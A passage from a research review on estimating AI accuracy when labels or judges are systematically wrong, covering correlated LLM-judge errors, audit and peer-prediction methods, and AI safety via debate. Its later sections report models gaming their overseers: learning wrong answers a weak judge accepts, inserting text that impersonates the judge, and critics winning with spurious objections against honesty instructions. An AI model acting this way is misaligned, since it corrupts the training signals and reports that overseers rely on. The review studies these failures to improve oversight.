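In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found much the same with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right on 72% of items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them access to the reference labels.

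Both studies may overstate how much the judges share real mistakes. A third of Kohli's items came from the items people disagreed on most, and some of these presumably have more than one reasonable answer. If all nine judges chose a reasonable answer that fewer people preferred, the study counted nine errors.

Wrong reference labels have a similar effect, because every judge that answers a mislabeled item correctly is marked wrong on it. Suppose several judges make independent errors on 5% of yes/no items, and 4% of the labels are wrong. Each judge will appear to be wrong on 8.6% of items, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.40. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of their labels and saw little change, but their judges were much weaker and made far more errors than there were bad labels. Some of the 0.56 for the three leading models could therefore come from wrong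 labels in the benchmark.

Repeated answers from one model cannot replace a panel of different models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that repeated answers to an item were strongly correlated for every model and prompt tested, which made a simple latent-class model biased and overconfident. The paper adds a term for this correlation. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption that answers are independent altogether, because language models share training data and alignment methods. Without that assumption, a panel's answers yield a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

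### Correcting a judge with a checked sample

A safer approach is to have people check some of the AI judge's verdicts. If a judge catches 80% of a chatbot's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, the share of replies that it flags is not the share that are unsafe. A formula that Rogan and Gladen studied in 1978 makes the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

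If a judge flags 80% of unsafe replies, 5% of safe ones, and 14% of replies overall, the true share of unsafe replies is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 12%. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is the 5% here. It would be 15% if that rate were 2%, and 8% if the rate were 8%. A checked sample of 100 replies would contain about 88 safe ones and four or five false alarms, which is hardly enough to tell these rates apart.

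In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more out of a small sample of outputs with both human and AI labels by adding many outputs with AI labels only. Their method finds the failure rate and the judge's detection and false-alarm rates that best explain all the labels. Unlike earlier versions, it limits the judge's two rates to ranges that the human-checked sample makes plausible.

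On real data, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and so reduced the typical error (its square root) by up to about 5%. Estimating the rates separately for cases where the judge was more confident and cases where it was less confident reduced the squared error by up to about 30%, and the typical error by up to about 16%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

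The method makes estimates steadier but introduces some bias. If an evaluator fixes the judge's rates at the wrong values, more data will not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate most. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. If the people who checked the sample tend to make the same mistakes as the judge, they will confirm those mistakes.

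The checked sample must also come from the system under evaluation. A judge may easily spot errors in one agent's short, tidy records but miss them in another agent's long ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that evaluators can't in general apply a judge's error rates on one agent to another. It recommends correcting the score only when the checked sample covers the agent being evaluated, and reporting a range otherwise.

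### Audits by people who also make mistakes

Often the people who check the sample are ordinary coders, and an expert reviews only some of their labels. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, designed a method for this arrangement. Every item has an automated score, a random sample also has labels from two coders, and a random part of that sample has an expert's verdict. The method first learns to predict the expert's verdict from the score and the coders' labels. It then corrects these predictions using the cases that the expert did review:

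corrected label = prediction + (expert's verdict − prediction) / probability of review

Suppose the method predicts 0.6 for an item that the expert would label 1, and the expert reviews one item in four. If the expert reviews this item, its corrected label is 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.25, or 2.2. Otherwise it stays at 0.6. The average over the four equally likely cases is (2.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4, or 1. The average would still be 1 if the prediction were much worse, though individual estimates would vary more. A second correction of the same kind extends the result from the audited sample to the whole collection.

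The method relies on the known probability of review, so it does not assume that the coders are independent or even competent. Letting the expert pick interesting cases removes this protection. The expert may focus on items on which the coders disagree, but some items on which they agree must also have a chance of review, or the coders' shared mistakes will stay hidden.

Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated data and about 116,000 Wikipedia comments. They used it to estimate how a label relates to another feature, such as how a comment's hostility relates to whether its writer was logged in. Its typical error was 10% to 17% lower than when using only the expert's verdicts, except in the hardest simulation, where the coders' labels carried little information and the error was only about 1% lower. Treating the coders' majority label as the truth produced 95% confidence intervals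 that never contained the right value in any of these tests, because the coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

The majority label did better on a simpler target, the share of items with a positive label. In two of the three simulations, its estimate was slightly closer to the truth than the new method's, apparently because mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. Its confidence intervals were still much too narrow, though, and an evaluator with real data couldn't know whether the mistakes had cancelled.

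The corrected estimate shows what the expert would have said about every item. If the expert is biased, the estimate has the same bias, as Chew and Williams confirmed in a further simulation.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the trouble isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgments, called complementary labels, to estimate accuracy on multiple-choice questions. If a question has K options, one of them is right and K − 1 are wrong. When a model gives a wrong answer, the chance that it picked the particular option that the expert ruled out is 1 / (K − 1), as long as that option is a random draw from the wrong ones. So if the model picks the ruled-out option with frequency q:

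accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q

With four options and a q of 5%, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%.

Yin and colleagues pick an option at random for each question and ask the specialist in that field whether it is the answer. A "no" provides a complementary label, and a "yes" provides an ordinary one. The draw must be random because experts who could choose which option to reject would probably pick an obviously wrong one. A good model would never choose that option, so the formula would give an accuracy of 100%.

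A complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one, so matching the precision of a given number of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy times as many complementary labels. That is about 3.4 times as many in the example above, but 71 times as many for a model that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options. When Yin and colleagues used complementary labels alone on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, which made it almost useless. On medical abstracts, the standard deviation was about one point. Combining the two kinds of label gave steadier results than either alone.

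The researchers created their complementary labels from known answers, so the labels contained none of the mistakes that real specialists would make. The formula magnifies the effect of such mistakes. Suppose specialists reject the right answer one time in ten when asked about it. Only about 3% of the complementary labels are then wrong, but on those questions a model that is right 85% of the time will usually have picked the wrongly rejected option, and its estimated accuracy falls to 77%. The estimate falls less if the model makes the same mistakes as the specialists, so a less accurate model can get a higher score.

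### Checking that answers fit together

Evaluators can sometimes prove that answers are wrong without knowing the right ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and a 40% chance that it won't. These should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong. A common scoring rule penalizes a forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The total penalty is lower for 65% and 35% than for 70% and 40%, whether the bill passes (0.245 against 0.25) or fails (0.845 against 0.85).

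Evaluators can use disagreement between judges in a similar way. If two judges give different answers to 40% of a set of yes/no questions, exactly one is wrong on each of those questions, so at least one judge is wrong on at least 20% of the set. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning by working out every set of results logically compatible with the judges' answers. An evaluator who requires each judge to be 90% accurate can then tell when they cannot all meet that standard. Unlike a latent-class model, this method doesn't assume independent errors, because the possible results include those in which the judges share mistakes.

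Such checks can't establish that an answer is right. A forecaster who gives the bill a 99% chance of passing and a 1% chance of failing is consistent, even if the bill has no chance of passing. Two judges who agree on every question may both be wrong every time. Training a model to be consistent, which a later section covers, also makes the check less informative, because the model may then pass without being more accurate.

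### Rewarding informative answers

Economists have looked for ways to reward people for honest answers when nobody can verify them. One is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 60% of respondents say that the capital of Canada is Toronto and 40% say Ottawa, but on average they predict that about 75% will say Toronto and 25% Ottawa. Using natural logarithms, Ottawa scores log(40/25), or 0.47, and Toronto scores log(60/75), or −0.22. A majority vote would choose Toronto, but the Bayesian truth serum favours Ottawa because people who know the capital also expect many others to get it wrong, while those who believe it is Toronto expect most people to agree.

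This method works only if some respondents know that the common answer is wrong. The clinicians Loren and Jean Chapman studied believed that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes. They would have given that answer honestly and expected their colleagues to do the same. If 90% gave it and respondents had predicted 90%, its score would be zero, and no one could tell from the results that it was wrong.

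*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts a related method, peer prediction, to language models. Several models answer a question. Another model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model is to give the answer it gave, before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one. If its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, it scores log(3), or 1.1. If the estimate falls to 10% instead, it scores −0.7. The expert can be small and weak because it only predicts answers and never judges which answer is correct.

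Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium under this rule, meaning that no model can increase its expected reward by answering dishonestly if the others answer honestly. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives higher rewards. The proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption when there are many participants and experts with varied beliefs. In experiments, an AI judge did worse than random guessing when it faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

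These theorems count an answer as honest if it states what the model believes, even if the belief is false. If most of the models share an error, a model that repeats it helps the expert predict the others' answers and earns a good score. Qiu and colleagues point out that a better-informed participant can often foresee other people's mistakes, so a full explanation of the right answer might also help the expert predict the wrong ones. A single letter on a multiple-choice test can't do that. The method therefore offers some protection against models that conceal what they know, but much less against models that share a sincere error.

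### Waiting for the outcome

Evaluators can score some judgments by waiting for the outcome. In a forecasting contest, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The squared penalty described above rewards honesty. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance has an expected penalty of 0.21 for saying so, but 0.25 for saying 90%. No model can have memorised the answers, because they don't exist when the forecasters respond, and the scores don't depend on a rater's opinion.

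Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. The professionals led in the early contests. The organisers score both groups against what actually happened, so an AI system that becomes better than the professionals can outscore them. It couldn't do so if the professionals' forecasts were the reference labels.

Such contests suit questions that have clear criteria and settle within a few months. Their results are weaker evidence about forecasts for the next decade, and they can't score answers to questions that no event will settle, such as which of two research proposals is better designed. An outcome can also be a poor criterion. Obermeyer and colleagues showed, for example, that a hospital bill is a misleading measure of how ill someone is.

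Acting on a judgment can also change the outcome. If an AI system warns that a patient is close to a breakdown and the clinic prevents it, the warning will count as a false alarm. One solution is to record the system's judgments for a trial period without showing them to the staff, although this is hard to defend if the clinic has good reason to think the warnings are right.

### Choosing a method for each kind of error

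If label errors are random, an evaluator can estimate accuracy using several raters and a latent-class model, as long as the raters work separately and have different sources of information. Having an expert check a random sample is still worthwhile, because agreement data alone can't show whether the errors are random.

Detecting systematic label error requires evidence from a source that doesn't share the mistake. Outcomes are the best source when they arrive soon enough and measure the right thing. Otherwise, an expert can review a random sample of the labels, or specialists can rule out answers within their own fields, but only if there is independent reason to trust these experts on this kind of question. Consistency checks take little effort and can expose some systematic errors, so they are useful even when nothing else is available. Latent-class models and peer prediction are unsuitable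 for this because both can score a widely shared mistake as correct.

Most of these methods give misleading results on indeterminate items because they assume that each item has one right answer. A latent-class model will treat a reasonable minority view as an error. With four options, the formula for complementary labels assumes that an unacceptable answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option an expert rejected. If two of the options are acceptable and experts reject only the other two, the chance is one in two, so the formula makes the model look worse than it is. An evaluator could instead have experts mark every option they would reject, and report how often the model picks one of those. The truth serum can help here because it encourages raters to report what they really think, and the evaluator needs to know the spread of honest opinions on an indeterminate item.

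## Debate before a judge who is systematically wrong

Most methods for estimating accuracy need someone who can judge at least a sample of the answers well. On some tasks nobody can, because the answers are too long or technical, or because everyone qualified to check them tends to make the same mistakes. Debate, a form of scalable oversight, is meant for such tasks. It keeps the imperfect judge and adds a second AI system to look for faults in the first system's answer.

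### How debate and consultancy work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. If developers use the verdicts for training, the winner gets the reward, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a 200-page contract allows a tenant to sublet, but has no time to read it. One debater says it does and quotes clause 14. The other replies that clause 92 cancels clause 14 for commercial tenants. The judge now has to read only two clauses. Debate works if lies are harder to defend than to refute, as they are here.

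Suppose the judge wrongly believes that an earlier clause always overrides a later one. An honest debater who argues that the later clause prevails will lose this case and every similar one. Training then rewards the false answer, and the debaters may learn to look for such disputes. When models learn to exploit a judge's errors, it is called judge hacking.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In the common version, the experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used this version with questions about science-fiction stories that the AI systems could read and the judges could not. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which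 made the judges less accurate, but their accuracy improved when stronger models debated each other.

In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend. If it is right on 75% of the questions, a judge who always believes it scores 75%. Debate can therefore beat ordinary consultancy and still do worse than always believing the AI system. It is also easier for debate to help when the judge can't see the story, because a debater can win by quoting the relevant passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks with no hidden text, and on these, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without help.

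### An allowance for the judge's errors

In a 2025 post, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considered how to protect debate against a judge's errors when nobody knows which of the judge's answers are wrong. The theory begins with an ideal procedure that breaks a hard question into a huge number of small ones for people to answer. Running it in full is infeasible, so two debaters argue about what answer it would produce, and people answer only the few small questions on which the dispute depends.

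Asking again takes care of random errors in those answers, but where people are systematically wrong, the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions. The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones:

probability that people answer a question drawn from μ wrongly ≤ ε

Here μ is a distribution, which specifies how often each question comes up.

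Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob, the challenger, tries to refute her. The post then adds a rule that lets Bob choose a set of questions, making up no more than ε of μ, and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives every such replacement. Bob could have chosen the questions that people actually get wrong, so her argument survives those errors too.

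Suppose Alice claims that a bridge design is safe. If her whole case depends on one question about the steel, Bob can overrule the answer and win, even if the answer was right. If she has three independent arguments, each sufficient by itself, and Bob's allowance lets him overrule the answers behind only two of them, she wins. The rule therefore protects against convincing falsehoods, but it also rejects true claims supported by only one fragile argument.

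A commenter on the post gave an extreme example. Suppose the debate is about whether a computer program ever stops running, and μ covers all possible programs equally. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could overrule all of them. Alice would win only if she could prove her claim without help from the judge. The problem is less severe if μ covers only questions that arise in debates about this program, since Bob's allowance would then let him overrule only a few of the relevant ones.

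In practice, Bob's set is also far too large to write down, so the post suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether each question belongs to the set. Resetting the copy after every question keeps it from adapting its choices to the debate. The organisers can test the copy on random questions from μ to check that it doesn't place too many in the set. But the copy would need to have worked out a good strategy in advance, which the post concedes could be very hard.

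### How a small error rate can grow

The value of ε depends on which questions it covers. People may rarely be wrong about the questions they ordinarily answer, but trained debaters won't necessarily ask ordinary questions. Suppose people are wrong on a fraction ε of ordinary questions, and debaters are k times as likely to raise one of those as any other question. Then:

share of wrong answers in debates = kε / (kε + 1 − ε)

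If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and k is 10, about 9% of the answers in debates are wrong. If k is 100, about half are. An allowance of 1% would then be much too small, even though the original estimate of people's accuracy was correct.

Something similar happens when a single model trains against a fixed judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models to solve school mathematics problems, using another model's approval as the reward. At a fixed threshold for approval, one judge accepted 27% of a model's wrong answers at first and 86% later in training. By then the model was producing the kinds of wrong answer that the judge tended to accept. A stronger judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to make 31.

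Another comment on the UK AISI post asked how anyone could measure ε. Many of the questions people would have to answer in a debate have no true answers to compare theirs with. One reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which provides some information about ε if μ is known. The post points out that developers can always see which questions trained debaters raise. Developers could therefore give a random sample of these questions to a better-resourced team and count how often it overturned the original answers.

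This would reveal errors that extra effort can correct, but not errors the team shares. A panel of the clinicians in the Chapmans' studies, for example, would have confirmed one another's invalid signs. The estimate would also go out of date as training changed the debaters' questions, so developers would have to repeat the exercise.

The other reply was that developers could choose ε by raising Bob's allowance until the AI systems could no longer make useful progress, then lowering it a little. In the reply's own words, this option "isn't amazing". It gives the largest allowance that still permits useful work, but the judge's real error rate may be higher than that.

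Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have paid strikingly little attention to the psychology of the human judgments that AI training depends on. Several recent experiments have begun to examine how people judge AI systems' arguments.

### Can debate correct people's mistaken beliefs?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who often began with a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects, including supersonic passenger aircraft. American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft, but someone who thinks that none ever existed may believe the policy concerned only exploratory research.

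Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In each round, neither saw the other's argument until it had given its own. Judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, and about half the people in each condition began with the false view of the general subject.

| Condition | Right before | Right after |
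|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the rise in the first row was statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

The improvement from debate is encouraging, but accuracy started at 41.3%, so judges who tossed a coin after the debate would also have improved, to 50% on average. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had tossed coins, at least 53 would have been right about one time in eleven. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, about nine points, could also easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues add the people who read a debate before joining a group discussion. Of this larger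 group, 61.3% were right after the debate.

People's confidence helped predict whether they were right. Of the judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but these were only 28% of the pool. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate also helped. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after the debates, up from 45.8% before. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

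The debaters in this experiment argued for assigned statements and had no training in winning over these judges. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, the results therefore concern average debates, not the worst ones a debater could produce. The experiment didn't test what happens when a debater looks for the judge's weak spots.

### When presentation affects the verdict

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much rhetorical strategies can sway human judges. They created 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each, one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 debates, one side used one of four strategies designed to exploit a bias in human judgment, sometimes for the true answer and sometimes against it. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

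The strategies moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A shift of that size in the opponent's favour would reduce a truthful debater's win rate from, for example, 60% to about 51%. The estimates for individual strategies ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, and the study found no evidence that the strategies differed in effect.

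The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the strategy had swayed at least one of six AI models and moved none in the other direction. It may be larger with debaters trained to win, since the debaters in the study were only following instructions. The effects might cancel out if both sides learned the same strategies, but the study didn't test this because only one debater in each debate used a strategy. Debate will remain useful in training only if persuasive techniques don't help false answers more than true ones.

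Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial order effect. But that debater always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so some of the difference may be because the first pair of stories was easier. The two figures average about 52%, which suggests that these debates did little to help people find the culprit.

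People who correctly identified which side had used a strategy chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so teaching judges to recognise manipulation might help. However, people identified the side after giving their verdict, and those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

### Deferring to an AI system that is usually right

In most of these experiments, the judge has no reason to expect one debater to be right. In practice, a judge may know which answer the AI system prefers and that the system is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments under those conditions, with protocols much simpler than a full debate.

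In one study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which was right on exactly three of the four when asked directly. Half of the participants first read arguments GPT-3.5 had written for both answers. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but would have scored 75% by always accepting GPT-3.5's original answer.

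Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, and the analysis found no significant overall benefit. But the arguments helped on questions that the AI system had got wrong. This result was exploratory, but it concerns the errors that oversight is meant to catch. If an AI system is right 99% of the time, a method could catch most of its errors and barely change overall accuracy.

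Recchia and colleagues gave people more time in the other experiment. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

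Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI system outperformed both people working alone and the AI system alone. They suggest that this was partly because participants used a simple strategy of answering a question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the AI system's answer.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of yes/no questions. If she guesses the rest, she scores 60% on average. If she instead accepts the AI system's answers to the questions she doesn't know, and it is right on 75% of them, she scores 80% without assessing a single argument. But if the AI system correctly answers every question she knows, she scores no better than the AI system alone. An experiment with a weak AI system can therefore produce an apparent success that disappears with a stronger one.

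Deference also affects the labels. If raters always accept the AI system's answer, their labels will contain all its mistakes and match its answers perfectly. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general, but the experiments do show why researchers should compare any protocol with simply accepting the AI system's answer.

### AI models as judges

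Human judges are too slow for most AI training, so developers would probably use AI judges for much of it. Carro and colleagues put their debates to several models and found mixed results:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
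| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information but could still mislead them.

In another version of the experiment, which comes closer to a systematically wrong judge, the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief about the general subject, then measured whether debate corrected their answers about specific claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, with accuracy rising from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it still got about four in five answers wrong. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some models may have stayed in character,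 so the results may reflect how they follow instructions more than how they change their minds.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of AI judges, because theorists had suggested that varied juries might make judge hacking harder. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it during discussion 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Increasing the size of a panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

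### Better labels for training

In training, a judge's verdict serves as the reference label for an answer, so a wrong verdict rewards the wrong behaviour. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined whether debate makes these labels more accurate, but did not train a model on them. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or visual logic problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

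Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points. These errors are especially harmful in training because they reward the model for faulty reasoning.

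The critics in the unsuccessful pairs were no better than the judges at telling good solutions from bad ones. The judges in these pairs became less likely to check the solution once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an account of their research that adds mathematics problems, emphasises a different condition, that the judge must be above a certain level of ability.

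### Training with debate

Accurate labels at the start of training may not stay accurate once a model starts to exploit the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge that sees an answer but has no reference solution doesn't reliably track whether the answer is correct. Wang's experiments show how far approval and accuracy can diverge. These are three of the results for the smaller model after 150 training steps:

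| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% and 58% | 33% and 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% and 91% | 33% and 25% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% and 100% | 33% and 2% |

In a control experiment, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. A larger model's accuracy rose by about five points, but the smaller model showed no clear gain. So the judge didn't necessarily cause the smaller model's failure to improve, although the judge's rising approval was still misleading.

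Adding a debate can slow this process. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training.

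The same model played both roles in the debate. As Alice, it wrote a solution. As Bob, it wrote a critique, and the judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the comparison, the judge voted on Alice's solution without a critique. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one run that rewarded correct answers directly:

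| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers. This figure is rough because it is the ratio of two small differences and the result for true answers came from a single run. The more important result came later in training, when accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell with the judge alone. As accuracy fell, rewards continued to rise, and Alice learned to add comments that impersonated the judge.

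When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, Alice learned to exploit it sooner. Letting her reply to Bob's critique almost made up for the weaker judge. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add nothing, but they did no training, and Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from a reply with the normal judge.

The result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit can also block valid critiques.

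Bob's behaviour also shows that the reward can override instructions. One prompt told Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded Bob for convincing the judge that Alice was wrong. By the end of training, Bob rarely conceded and often attacked minor ambiguities in the question. In a separate experiment, the researchers used true answers to train Bob to recognise whether solutions were correct, which Bob learned fairly well. Progress was slow when they instead rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, so knowing the truth gave Bob only a limited advantage in persuading this judge.

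*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already reported the first improvement in debate from training, in an easier setting where the questions were about stories that the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues also describe a recent mathematics experiment in which debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge is sound just because the model is improving.

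### Where there is no answer key

The researchers could score the judge in all these experiments only because they had an answer key. The detective stories had solutions, the programs and mathematics problems had checkable answers, and Recchia and colleagues had experts verify their legal and medical questions. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements, which no specialist checked, so some of their labels may be wrong.

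In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a developer with only the judge and no answer key would see approval rising and would probably conclude that training was going well. The developer could still notice the problem with Bob's long critiques, because Bob was winning almost every debate. But the researchers needed the answers to confirm that a word limit kept the judge accurate, because evenly matched debaters may both be arguing honestly or may be equally good at exploiting the judge.

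The experiments therefore don't settle whether true answers have an advantage on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. In a mathematics debate, one debater can point to a faulty line and the judge can check it. In a debate about whether a set of experiments shows that an AI system is safe, the debaters may agree on every result but disagree about how much weight each deserves. The judge then has no single line to check, and may share the mistaken assumptions that made the question hard. Kenton and colleagues warn that plausible arguments may be much harder to distinguish from sound ones in such cases.

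Some questions also have more than one reasonable answer, but the debates described here still end with a verdict for or against one answer. A developer who keeps only the winner creates the same problem as an evaluator who forces raters to choose one label. Allowing the judge to declare a draw would preserve more information, but in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debates with draws did no better than training with the judge alone.

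For some questions, researchers could wait for the outcome, as in forecasting contests. For example, two AI systems could debate whether a published experiment will replicate, and the researchers could score the judge after another laboratory repeats the experiment.

Researchers could also test whether trained debaters seek out a judge's errors. They could give an AI judge a false rule that affects about 1% of ordinary questions, train debaters to win before that judge without telling them about the rule, and record the share of debates that depend on it. If that share rose from 1% to 30%, it would show that an error rate measured on ordinary questions is a poor guide to safety. If it stayed near 1%, the result would be encouraging, but only for errors like the planted one.

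## Training models from weak labels or none

In the debate experiments, a weak AI judge read arguments before rewarding a stronger model. Developers can also leave out the arguments and train the stronger model directly on a weaker model's labels, hoping it learns the task without learning the weaker model's mistakes. Some researchers use no outside labels at all. Researchers have mostly tried both methods on tasks with a good answer key, which lets them check whether the trained model is more accurate than its labels.

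### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what might happen when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, with a small model standing in for the people. They trained this weak teacher on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. To see how well the larger model could do with perfect supervision, they trained another copy of it on true labels and called that result the ceiling.

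Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the teacher and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

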